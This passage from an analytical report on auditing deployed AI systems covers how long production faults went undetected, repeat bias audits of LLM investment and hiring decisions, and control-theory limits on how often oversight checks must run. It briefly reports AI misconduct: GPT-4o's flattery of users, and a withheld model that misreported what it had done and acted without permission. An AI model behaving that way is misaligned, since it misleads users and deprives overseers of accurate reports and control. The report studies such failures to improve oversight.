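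xAI did have a review process for changes to the prompt, but in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) the company said that this change had bypassed it. The company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, which it blamed on a former OpenAI employee. After the May incident it promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*.

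Less than two months later, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). An update to the code around the bot had restored a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. xAI said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that it saw bad replies the next morning and began investigating at once. The update ran for 16 hours before the company switched the bot off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

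xAI's engineers found the lines responsible by experimenting with the instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. A reviewer who read only the current prompt might never have seen these lines, since they came from code that the company had meant to abandon.

### Detection delays compared

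The table lists the faults from the shortest delay to the longest. Where a company gives no date of diagnosis, the table uses the date of repair, so some of the true delays may be shorter.

| Fault | Began | Established by | Detection delay | Repaired | Published scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, old instructions | 7 July 2025, 11 p.m. | 8 July, morning | Under 13 hours | 8 July, about 3 p.m. (bot switched off) | – |
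| Grok, altered prompt | 14 May 2025 | 15 May | Under 2 days | By 15 May | – |
| GPT-4o, flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 days | 29 April | ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users |
| Claude Code, length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days | 20 April | – |
| Claude, corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days | 2 September | "A small subset of users" |
| Claude, compiler fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9–10 days, 17–18 days | Same dates | – |
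| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days | 10 April | – |
| Claude, misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days | 4–18 September | 0.8–16% of Sonnet 4 requests; about 30% of Claude Code users |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days | 7 April | – |
| ChatGPT, goblins | November 2025 or earlier | November (the rise), about March 2026 (the cause) | About 4 months to the cause | From mid-March | 175% rise in the word |

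The median fault went unnoticed for about nine days, though ten faults at three companies are too few to make that figure reliable. Faults seem to have been noticed sooner when they were more obvious and affected more traffic. Grok's replies were outrageous and public, while the misrouting fault only made answers worse than usual and at first affected fewer than one in a hundred requests.

Overlapping faults also slowed diagnosis. Anthropic had three faults at once in late August 2025. In spring 2026 it had three within seven weeks, and the first two overlapped. Each fault affected different users on different dates, and together the complaints gave a vague impression that Claude had got worse.

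### More checks or different ones?

More frequent checks would have helped most with Grok. In May almost any question would have exposed the fault, so the delay depended only on when somebody checked. An automatic test every two hours would have found it after an hour on average. A program that compared the live prompt with the approved text every minute would have been even simpler, with no need to question Grok.

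Repeating the existing tests would not have caught the sycophancy in GPT-4o, because none of them measured it. One good sycophancy test before launch might have been enough. Different tests could also have caught two of the faults in Claude Code. A test that left a session idle for an hour and then continued it for several turns could have revealed the deleted reasoning, and the broader set of tests that exposed the length limit in April would presumably have exposed it before release too.

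Finding Anthropic's 2025 serving faults sooner would have taken both more frequent and more thorough checks. Until 29 August, counting the short requests that reached servers meant for long ones would probably have revealed the misrouting on the first day, while running an ordinary benchmark more often would have been a slow way to find it. After 29 August, frequent tests of the live service could have worked, and Anthropic has since said that it will run its quality evaluations there continuously. The corrupted output was easy to recognise but rare, so finding it quickly would have taken an automatic search for out-of-place characters in a large number of answers. Anthropic later added a test for such characters to its release process.

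OpenAI and Anthropic already had the relevant measurements for the goblins and the reduced reasoning in Claude Code, and judged them acceptable, so they would have learned little from another test of the same kind. OpenAI might have found the cause of the goblins months earlier by breaking the November figures down by personality. Anthropic might have reversed its decision to reduce reasoning sooner if it had given more weight to the complaints.

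An outside auditor who checked once a quarter would usually have missed these faults, even with a perfect test. The chance of a quarterly check falling within the five days of GPT-4o's flattery is about 5%, compared with 33% for the 30 days before Anthropic released its routing fix and under 1% for the 16 hours of Grok's old instructions.

All three companies responded by adding checks aimed at the fault they had just found. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, and xAI promised stricter review of its prompts. That should stop the same thing from happening again, but the next fault often came from somewhere else. Grok's failure in July came through old code, and Anthropic's faults of 2026 were in Claude Code, half a year after the company had promised better tests of how it serves its models. (Whether to test after every change, and how gradually to release it, is a question for a later section.)

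### Faults missing from the record

A fault appears in a table like this only if somebody notices it and the company confirms it and decides to describe it. Faults that people can see for themselves are the most likely to be included. ChatGPT users could post screenshots of the flattery, and programmers could tell that Claude Code had become forgetful. But if a hiring tool marks down a job applicant for a career gap, the applicant sees one rejection and has nothing to compare it with. Such faults probably last longer than the ones in the table, but the table doesn't show how much longer.

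Some faults also stay hidden until another change exposes them. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. The workaround also happened to hide a deeper compiler bug, which surfaced only in August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

The record leaves out successes too, because companies seldom publicise a fault they catch before release. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is an exception. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches.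 After the flattery incident, it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to hold a model back, and it did so with Astra.

Recent faults also bias the record, because the ones that take long to find aren't in it yet. Suppose faults are found at random times, on average a year after they begin. Of the faults that began exactly a year ago, people would have found 63% by now, after an average of only five months. Anyone judging from those known cases alone would think faults are found more than twice as fast as they really are.

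## How long does an audit result stay true?

An audit result can outlast the model it describes if later models behave the same way. In one study, language models favoured startup founders from elite universities in nearly every test over 13 months. But the size of the advantage changed, and the researcher could no longer access three of the first four models in the same way. How long a result stays true therefore depends partly on how precise it is.

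### Repeating an audit a year later

Facchini built a simple version of an investment fund's screening tool. Facchini prompted a language model to act as an experienced venture capitalist and gave it a short pitch for a language-learning app, including the founder's name and university. The model then decided whether to invest and how many euros.

Only the founder's name and university varied. Each of the 36 names signalled a gender and one of six origins, and each appeared with six universities, three elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious from the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged each of the 216 combinations 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

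The first wave, on 14 September 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. The second came exactly a year later and added Anthropic. The third came five weeks later and also tried five other pitches. The three waves took 248,400 calls.

The study uses the bias towards elite graduates because it is large and common, which makes changes in it easier to measure. Facchini doesn't claim that this bias is unfair, since an investor may learn something useful from a degree.

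### One model under the same name

By September 2026, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its original name. The prompts from the two years are identical to the last character, so they can't have caused any difference in the results.

The table gives each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely investments vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. A positive number means more money for the first group named.

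| Effect in GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university vs other | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female vs male | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French vs White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese vs White American | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish vs White American | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx vs White American | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma vs White American | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
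| University in China vs US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in UK vs US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The average advantage for elite graduates fell from €16,950 to €12,966. If every call counts as an independent observation, this fall is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.029 after a correction for testing nine effects). But the calls share only 36 names, and a result that depends on a few of them may not apply to other founders. When Facchini treated the names as the sample instead, no single effect had changed significantly after the correction. A joint test of all nine still gave *p* = 0.005, so differences this large would appear about once in 200 tries if nothing had changed. There is good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but much weaker evidence that any particular effect did.

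Nearly all of the fall in the elite advantage came from the American universities. Harvard's advantage over Utah dropped from €29,269 to €17,629, while Oxford's over Sussex fell only from €16,986 to €16,524. This breakdown was exploratory, but an auditor who had used only British universities would have seen no sign that the result was out of date.

### How much do results vary anyway?

The October repeat gives some idea of ordinary variation. The elite advantage in GPT-4.1 changed by about 0.01 in five weeks, compared with 0.10 over the year. The French effect changed by 0.07 in five weeks and 0.30 over the year. But the effect for female founders changed about as much in five weeks as it had in a year, so the change over the year may be noise.

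One repeat gives little basis for comparison, and some other models were less steady. The elite advantage rose by 0.06 in Mistral's new model and by 0.07 in DeepSeek's. It fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. So two of the five models that Facchini retested under the same name changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1 did in a year.

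GPT-5.6 Sol looks unstable, since its elite advantage had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. Claude's change is harder to dismiss, because the advantage it gave elite graduates nearly doubled in euros and the share of its answers that were exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. The model name and settings were the same both times, and Facchini can't say whether Anthropic had changed something or the model varies this much on its own.

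The day of the week might also matter. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) warns that a model's answers may follow a different distribution at different times, even under fixed conditions. Collecting more answers in one sitting doesn't solve this, because the average still depends on when the sitting took place. A weekly cycle probably doesn't explain the fall in the elite advantage, though. The first wave was on a Sunday and the second on a Monday, but the October repeat was also on a Sunday and its elite advantage matched the Monday figure.

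More repeat audits would settle much of this. *GardenBench* (2026) describes a general benchmark that costs less than $50 a run, cheap enough to run daily with the same questions. Repeating a bias audit every day for a few weeks would show how much its result varies from day to day, and an auditor could then judge a change over a year against that range.

### When a new model takes over

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with its successor. The elite advantage was positive in all of the study's 16 runs (originals, successors and repeats), but its size depended on the model and the measure used.

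| Provider | Old and new model | Elite advantage in euros | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1, V4 Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral | Large 2411, Large 2512 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

At Mistral, the advantage shrank in euros, but *d* more than doubled because the new model's investments varied much less. At OpenAI, the advantage nearly doubled in euros and *d* hardly changed. An audit report that gives only one of these measures could make a successor look better or worse than its predecessor.

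DeepSeek's bias also changed form. The old model funded 59% of founders and the new one 74%. The gap between elite and other founders in the chance of getting funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, but among funded founders, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who had repeated only the test on amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds.

Taken together, the nine effects differed between old and new models in all four pairs. For the elite advantage alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after the strictest correction. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day, but the old and new models in the other pairs were tested a year apart, so those comparisons mix the effect of a new model with anything else that changed in that time. This hardly matters to a company still relying on the old audit, because it faces both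 kinds of change.

### How much warning do providers give?

A company could plan a new audit for each model change if it knew the date in advance. Facchini found that providers' stated minimum notice periods for generally available models range from zero to six months. The table combines these findings with information from the companies' own pages, including Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

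| Company | Stated minimum notice | Recent practice | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, unless safety or compliance requires less | GPT-4.1: 3 months; GPT-5: 6 months | They fail |
| Mistral | 6 months | Large 2411: 3 months | They fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days | They fail |
| Together AI (hosts DeepSeek's models) | 2–3 weeks; 3 days before a redirect | DeepSeek V3.1: removal date only | They fail, or go to an upgraded model |
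| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3½ months; Gemini 3.7 Flash: none | They fail, or go to a newer model |

Facchini could compare promised and actual retirement notice for two of the audited models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2411. Both had three months' notice instead of six, and OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period. But providers do sometimes give the notice they promise. OpenAI gave the full six months for GPT-5, and every retirement that Anthropic lists came with at least 60 days' notice.

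None of these periods covers a full year, which is how long New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit. Anthropic comes closest in practice. It publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each model, and for its newest models this is about a year after release, so a company that audits a model at launch might be able to keep using it until the next annual audit. But Anthropic calls these dates tentative, and they don't guarantee uninterrupted access. Facchini notes that the Fable models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026.

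The contracts offer even less. Anthropic's 60 days appear in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, and Google's terms let it discontinue any API at any time without liability. Mistral promises reasonable notice before it discontinues a service, without saying how many days. Customers can leave if they don't like a change, but no contract that Facchini read entitles them to a stable model. These are public terms, and large customers may negotiate better ones.

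A failed request forces a company to choose a new model, but the company may not notice a redirect. Together AI redirects requests after three days if it considers the new version an upgrade. An upgrade can include new safety training, as long as prompts work much as before and the price rises by no more than 10%. A new model could meet those conditions and still treat job applicants differently from the old one. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring decisions by models from ten providers, found that models were 3.6% less likely to hire older workers after post-training, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. An upgrade usually involves the same kind of training, but less of it.

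Providers give no dates for most changes in how they serve an existing model. OpenAI says it may update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. The hourly checks described earlier found no changes at OpenAI, so these updates may be too small to pass that study's strict threshold.

### Recording which model answered

The first wave of the study shows why companies should keep records. In September 2025 the software didn't save the name of the model that answered. For three of the four models, billing records support the study's account of which model answered. For GPT-4.1, the one model that the year-long comparison depends on, OpenAI's usage history no longer reached back far enough, so the only evidence is the program that sent the requests.

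From the second wave on, Facchini logged both the model requested and the model named in the response. OpenAI can also return a "system fingerprint", a code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and settings, and Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* documentation describes a field for the version that produced the response. If such a field names the new model after a redirect, an employer who logs it would notice the switch. However, Facchini reports that providers announced the redirects and retirements in the study only on their websites.

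These labels are useful but limited. In the forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer sent four requests to one older OpenAI model and got one fingerprint three times and another once. A single new fingerprint may therefore mean only that a different group of servers answered. Conversely, Claude's results changed between September and October although the name in its responses stayed the same. Bruckner also points out that a name in a response doesn't prove that the advertised model wrote it.

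*FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a stronger record. The provider would publicly commit to a configuration, including the weights, hidden prompts and rule for picking tokens, without revealing them. Each response could then come with a proof that this configuration produced it, within small published tolerances. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer. An auditor could tie an audit result to one exact configuration, and a customer could tell whether that configuration was still in use.

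Auditors also need to record their own methods, including the prompts, scale, currency and rounding rules, because a change in any of these could look like a change in the model. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompt only because the original files had survived.

### Should auditors test one model or a whole class?

Facchini explains the results by distinguishing a bias from the evidence for it. A whole class of models can share a bias, perhaps because they learn from similar data, but an audit measures one model on one date. Even if the bias persists after the provider replaces that model, the measurement no longer describes the system in use.

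One response is to give customers more control, through stable versions, binding notice periods and a record of which model answered. Another is to audit a provider's successive models as a class, testing them for the same bias. This works only if the bias is common to the class.

The evidence is fairly strong for elite education. In the last wave, six models each judged six pitches, and the advantage remained in 33 of the 36 combinations after correction. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini had written down the expected direction before collecting these data.

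The rest of the theory came after the first two waves, so those waves aren't an independent test of it. The choice of bias also favours the theory, because Facchini wanted one that was present in all the models. The 16 runs involve only ten different models. Even if a quarter of all models lacked the elite advantage, ten chosen at random would all show it about 6% of the time.

Racial bias in hiring behaves differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of applications that differed in the race suggested by the applicant's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. One old model can't establish a trend, but an auditor who assumed the later models shared its bias would have been wrong about all of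 them. The paper suggests that developers' training against bias caused the reversal. If so, biases that developers try to remove may be the least likely to persist, while a preference for famous universities could last because few people have tried to train it away.

*Monocultural Biases* gives another reason to test many models. If employers use models with similar biases, the same applicants may lose out across the labour market, and an audit of a single tool can't measure that. The study found that rates of this systemic exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

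For the hiring tool, a class audit could show which biases to look for whenever the supplier changes the model. It couldn't certify the new model, because even a bias that every earlier model shared can change in size or move from one decision to another. The employer would still need to test the tool it uses on more than one kind of job. In Facchini's last wave, changing only the startup's line of business changed the elite advantage by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 within each model except GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1's advantage changed by less than that in a year.

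## How varied must the checks be?

Checks on an AI system must be able to tell apart any two faults that call for different responses, and somebody must be able to make those responses. An auditor doesn't have to match everything the system can do. Both points follow from a theorem that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Information about a fault that grows by itself must also arrive faster than the fault grows, according to a later theorem from control engineering. Both theorems are proven, but it is much less certain how well AI systems fit their assumptions.

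### Variety and regulators

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states a thing can take. Engineers often measure it in bits. Since *n* bits distinguish 2^*n* states, a thing with eight states has a variety of 3 bits.

In this theory, a regulator is anything that acts to keep a system's outcomes within bounds when disturbances would otherwise push them out. A thermostat that holds a water bath between 36 and 37°C is a regulator, and so is a cyclist who stays upright in a gusty wind.

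For the hiring tool, the disturbances include model updates, new prompts and changes in who applies. The outcome is how the tool treats applicants. The auditor usually can't change the tool, so the regulator is the auditor, the employer and the supplier together.

### The law of requisite variety

Suppose an update can shift the scores of applicants with career gaps by 0, −1, −2 or −3 points. The employer finds out which shift happened and can then either leave those applicants' scores alone or add 2 points to them. The table shows the remaining error.

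| Shift caused by the update | Leave scores alone | Add 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −3 | −3 | −1 |

The employer's best policy is to leave the first two shifts uncorrected and add 2 points after the other two. The remaining error is then always 0 or −1. No policy can make the error the same every time, because two responses aren't enough for four shifts. If the employer could add 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, the error would always be 0.

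Ashby proved in general that with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, there must be at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. The proof assumes that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, as they do in each column of the table. Each response can then produce a given outcome for only one disturbance. All *c* responses together can produce that outcome for at most *c* disturbances, so *r* disturbances need at least *r*/*c* outcomes. In the example, that is 4/2 = 2.

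If *V* is variety in bits, and *D*, *R* and *O* stand for disturbances, responses and outcomes, the division becomes a subtraction:

*V*(*O*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*)

This is the law of requisite variety. It is about the ways a table can be filled in, so no experiment or invention can overturn it. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square but three can't.

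Disturbances are seldom equally likely, and a second version of the law allows for this by using entropy, *H*, which measures average uncertainty in bits:

*H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*D*) + *H*(*R* | *D*) − *H*(*R*)

Here *H*(*R* | *D*) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. The proof starts with the joint uncertainty of disturbance and response, which equals both *H*(*D*) + *H*(*R* | *D*) and *H*(*R*) + *H*(*D* | *R*). The assumption about columns implies that *H*(*D* | *R*) is at most *H*(*O* | *R*), which is at most *H*(*O*). Replacing *H*(*D* | *R*) with *H*(*O*) and rearranging gives the inequality.

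If 70% of updates cause no shift and each of the three possible shifts has a 10% chance, *H*(*D*) is 1.36 bits. The employer's policy adds 2 points in 20% of cases, so *H*(*R*) is 0.72 bits, and at least 0.63 bits of uncertainty about the outcome must remain. *H*(*R* | *D*) is zero here because the same shift always gets the same response. If two managers react differently to the same finding, *H*(*R* | *D*) becomes positive, and some of the variety in the employer's responses does not reduce uncertainty about the outcome.

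### One response to many faults

The assumption about columns often fails, and then fewer responses may be enough. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Two drinks are enough for the three guests, because sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B.

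Going back to an AI system's previous version can work like the sherry. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in April 2025, it removed the flattery, and the same step would have removed almost any other fault the update had introduced. An employer who can switch back may therefore need only two responses, keeping the update or switching back, however many faults the update might contain. But the employer can't switch back once the provider retires the old model, and switching back doesn't fix a fault that comes from the applicants or the system's memory.

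Ashby extended the law to cases where a single response can lead up to *k* disturbances to the same outcome. The minimum number of outcomes then falls from *r*/*c* to *r*/(*kc*). So even if an AI system has far more possible faults than its auditor has tests, the auditor won't necessarily fail.

### Which distinctions matter

The number of disturbances depends on what the auditor is trying to protect. A language model can produce more different replies than anyone could list, but if the aim is only to stop the hiring tool from marking down applicants with career gaps, two versions of the model that differ in tone count as the same state. Ashby insisted on settling the goal before discussing regulation because the goal differs between systems, as with a cat that must stay dry and a fish that must stay wet.

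A narrow goal also makes the task feasible. According to Ashby's *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted 1991), complex systems involve far more information than the systems physicists and chemists usually study, so the limit is likely to determine which strategy can work.

An audit's tests must distinguish between the system states that need different responses. None of OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update could distinguish a model that flatters users from a normal one, so the tests had no variety where the company needed it.

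Findings also have to lead to action. If the employer can only keep the hiring tool or drop it, its responses amount to 1 bit. A more detailed audit might help it choose correctly, but can't give it a third option. An auditor who reports to nobody with power over the tool does not help regulate it, however good the tests are.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes a system's intrinsic variety (what it can do) from its effective variety (what it will do). Only effective variety counts towards Ashby's law. An employer may have a contractual right to suspend the hiring tool at any time, but it can't use that right at the weekend if nobody on duty has the authority. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, describes a remedy from the management theorist Stafford Beer, in which serious alarms bypass the management hierarchy and go to the person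 accountable.

Good regulation can also hide the disturbances it deals with. Ashby imagined choosing between two water baths after a day of similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose temperature record shows no sign of them. Similarly, a steady fairness score could mean that the hiring tool never changed, or that the employer corrected it every week. An auditor needs the record of corrections as well as the score to tell which.

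### The argument against one-off audits

AI agents choose many of their steps while they run, so their designers can't list every sequence of actions in advance. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) used Ashby's law to argue that a single audit is unsuitable as the only oversight for a fleet of such agents, because it happens once while the agents keep producing new behaviour.

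Janssen describes this as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", and calls the claim a defensible but contestable inference. Janssen doesn't count the disturbances or the responses, so the paper can't show how far a single audit would fall short. *The CASE Framework* repeats the argument in nearly the same words, but overstates how directly the law applies to agents by calling the application "direct".

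The argument seems right about an audit that produces only a certificate, since a certificate doesn't respond to anything that happens later. It is weaker when an audit leads to a lasting restriction. Ashby contrasted a fencer without armour, who has to watch and answer every move, with a tortoise, whose shell blocks many kinds of bites and blows without any information about them. If a company stops an agent from sending email because of an audit, the agent can't leak passwords by email next month, whatever new behaviour it develops. The restriction also blocks legitimate emails, and somebody still has to check that it remains in place, since developers can now replace an agent's tools during a session.

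Janssen also shows why collecting more records may not help. Suppose one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a planned merger and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A log shows that both acted within their permissions. There was a breach if information from the documents reached the traders, and the log would look the same either way. More entries of the same type wouldn't separate the two cases, but a single entry tracing the message back to its source could. Janssen plans to test this by giving three panels of experts different kinds of record, but the paper reports no results.

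### How fast information must arrive

A regulator with the right responses can still be too slow. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* calls this a lack of temporal variety.

In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's crew can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second, which gives them about 6.3 bits of control a second. Because this is normally enough to steer safely, the gusts, traffic and shoals that the crew must respond to can't normally amount to more than that.

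The data-rate theorem gives the exact minimum rate at which a regulator must receive information to control deviations that grow by themselves. Several engineers proved versions of it, including Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter. If a deviation multiplies by a factor *λ* greater than 1 in each unit of time, the regulator must receive more than log₂ *λ* bits per unit of time to bring it under control. For several independent deviations, the minimum is the sum of their separate minimums, and deviations that shrink by themselves add nothing to it.

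Suppose the hiring tool learns from recruiters' decisions, and the recruiters rely on its scores, so that a small bias feeds on itself and doubles every week. Then *λ* is 2 and the minimum is 1 bit a week. The reason is easiest to see with numbers:

1. The auditor knows only that the gap between two groups' scores is somewhere between −4 and +4 points.
2. A check shows which group is ahead, which is 1 bit. This cuts the range in half.
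3. The employer corrects the scores by 2 points, to the middle of the remaining range. The gap is now at most 2 points in either direction.
4. A week later it has doubled, and is again somewhere between −4 and +4.

One bit a week is therefore only just enough to keep the gap within 4 points, and any new disturbance can push it beyond that. An ordinary pass-or-fail result is less useful, because a "fail" doesn't show which group is ahead. It also carries a full bit only if passing and failing are equally likely. If the tool fails one check in twenty, the average result carries about 0.29 bits.

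Shrinking the bias takes more information than containing it. Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2016), in *The value of timing information in event-triggered control*, derived the information rate needed to shrink a deviation at a chosen speed. To halve this bias every week, the employer would need at least 2 bits a week.

### Bits per check and checks per month

Checks can be less frequent if each one provides more information. If a deviation doubles every *τ* days and checks come every *T* days, each check must provide more than *T*/*τ* bits. The table applies this to the bias that doubles weekly.

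| Check interval | Growth between checks | Bits needed per check | Fewest possible results a check must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a week | 1.4 times | More than 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 week | 2 times | More than 1 | 3 |
| 2 weeks | 4 times | More than 2 | 5 |
| 4 weeks | 16 times | More than 4 | 17 |
| 13 weeks | 8,192 times | More than 13 | 8,193 |

A pass-or-fail check twice a week could be enough in principle, if each result were informative. An audit every four weeks would have to grade the bias on a scale with at least 17 levels. The number of bits per month is the same in every row, so in theory an auditor can freely trade frequency for detail, before considering costs.

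In practice, more exact corrections soon stop making up for longer intervals between audits. To keep the gap within 4 points between quarterly audits, each audit and correction would have to bring it to within about 0.0005 points of zero. A bias audit can hardly measure that precisely, since results for some of the models in Facchini's study changed noticeably in five weeks even though the models' names stayed the same. Even if it could, the theorem guarantees only that the gap will stay within some limit, which may be too wide for the people affected. For example, with audits every four weeks, a gap of half a point after one audit grows to 8 points before the next.

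### Alarms whose timing carries information

The table applies to checks on a fixed timetable. An alarm triggered when a deviation reaches an agreed size can work with fewer bits, because its timing also carries information. In Khojasteh and colleagues' model, a sensor watches the system constantly and sends a message only when the error reaches a known threshold. The timing therefore gives the size of the error, and the receiver needs only one more bit, for its direction. If messages arrive without delay, any average rate above zero is enough.

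Delay reduces this advantage. Past a critical delay, the sensor has to send more. When the delay equals the doubling time, which is one week for the hiring tool's bias, it cancels the benefit of the timing and the minimum is back to 1 bit a week. With longer delays, the minimum is higher. In the timeline at the start, analysts took two weeks to confirm an alarm about the tool, which would have more than cancelled the benefit if the bias doubled weekly.

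Such an alarm replaces scheduled reports but still needs continuous measurement. The model also assumes a perfect sensor and no other disturbances to the system, so an alarm based on a noisy fairness score would work less well.

### Checks at the same hour each week

The timing of checks matters for regular patterns too. According to the sampling theorem, a standard result in signal processing, evenly spaced measurements fully capture a pattern only if there are more than two in each cycle of its fastest part. With fewer, a fast cycle looks like a slow one or like no change, which engineers call aliasing. Checks every Monday at 9 a.m. always fall at the same point of a daily or weekly cycle, so they can't reveal either one. If checks are 25 hours apart, each falls an hour later in the day than the last, and a daily cycle looks like one that lasts 25 days.

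There is some evidence that language models have such cycles. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for nearly three months. The average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no overall trend. Regular cycles explained about 20% of the variation over time and together moved the score by 0.14 from peak to trough. The shortest cycle lasted 8.6 hours. Capturing it requires measurements less than 4.3 hours apart, so the study's three-hour spacing was just close enough.

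Suppose an auditor had asked the ten questions only on Mondays at 9 a.m. Chance would typically shift each weekly result by about 0.08, and averaging twelve weeks would reduce this to about 0.02. But if Monday at 9 a.m. were the peak of a weekly cycle, all twelve results would be roughly 0.07 too high, and averaging wouldn't remove the error. Spreading the checks over different days and hours, or choosing the times at random, would remove it.

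The study covers only one model and one problem. It suggests that providers may switch to cheaper ways of running a model when demand is high, but it doesn't establish the cause. Auditors can still apply the finding by moving a check to another hour, which takes very little extra work.

### Where these results stop applying

The data-rate theorem in its standard form is about linear systems, in which a deviation twice as large grows twice as fast. AI systems aren't linear, and their faults often appear in steps. Anthropic's misrouting fault grew from 0.8% to 16% of requests in 26 days, but most of the increase followed the load-balancing change of 29 August 2025, which no earlier estimate of growth could have predicted. Somebody who knew only the overall increase might wrongly conclude that the fault was doubling every six days, and use that rate to calculate how many bits a week it would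 take to contain it.

Control theorists have extended the theorem, but not to systems much like a commercial AI service. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that holding a system at a point, keeping it within a region and stabilising it from any starting state can be handled with similar methods if the system is linear, but are fundamentally different problems if it is nonlinear. Nair, Dey and Evans, in *Communication-Limited Stabilisability of Jump Markov Linear Systems*, derived minimum rates for a system that jumps at random between linear modes. Such a system is closer to an AI service whose provider sometimes replaces the model, but an outside auditor doesn't know what the modes are or how likely each jump is.

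Many faults don't grow. If an update takes 3 points off the scores of applicants with career gaps, it will probably still take off 3 points next month. The theorem's minimum is then zero bits, because there is no growth, yet the tool keeps turning away applicants every day. For faults like this, the case for frequent checks has to rest on the harm that builds up before the fault is detected.

The sampling theorem also doesn't work for sudden jumps. It sets the spacing between checks by the fastest cycle in the behaviour, and a jump has no fastest cycle, so no fixed spacing captures it exactly. Two checks can show that a jump happened between them, but not when.

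Ashby's law still holds despite these objections because it depends only on counting, whether a system changes smoothly or in jumps. The difficulty is knowing what to count. Grok's failure in July 2025 came from instructions that xAI had meant to abandon, and these are unlikely to have been on anyone's list of disturbances. An auditor needs some understanding of how the system works to draw up a useful list. The good regulator theorem, which Ashby later proved with Roger Conant, concerns how much understanding is needed.

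## Must the auditor have a model of the system?

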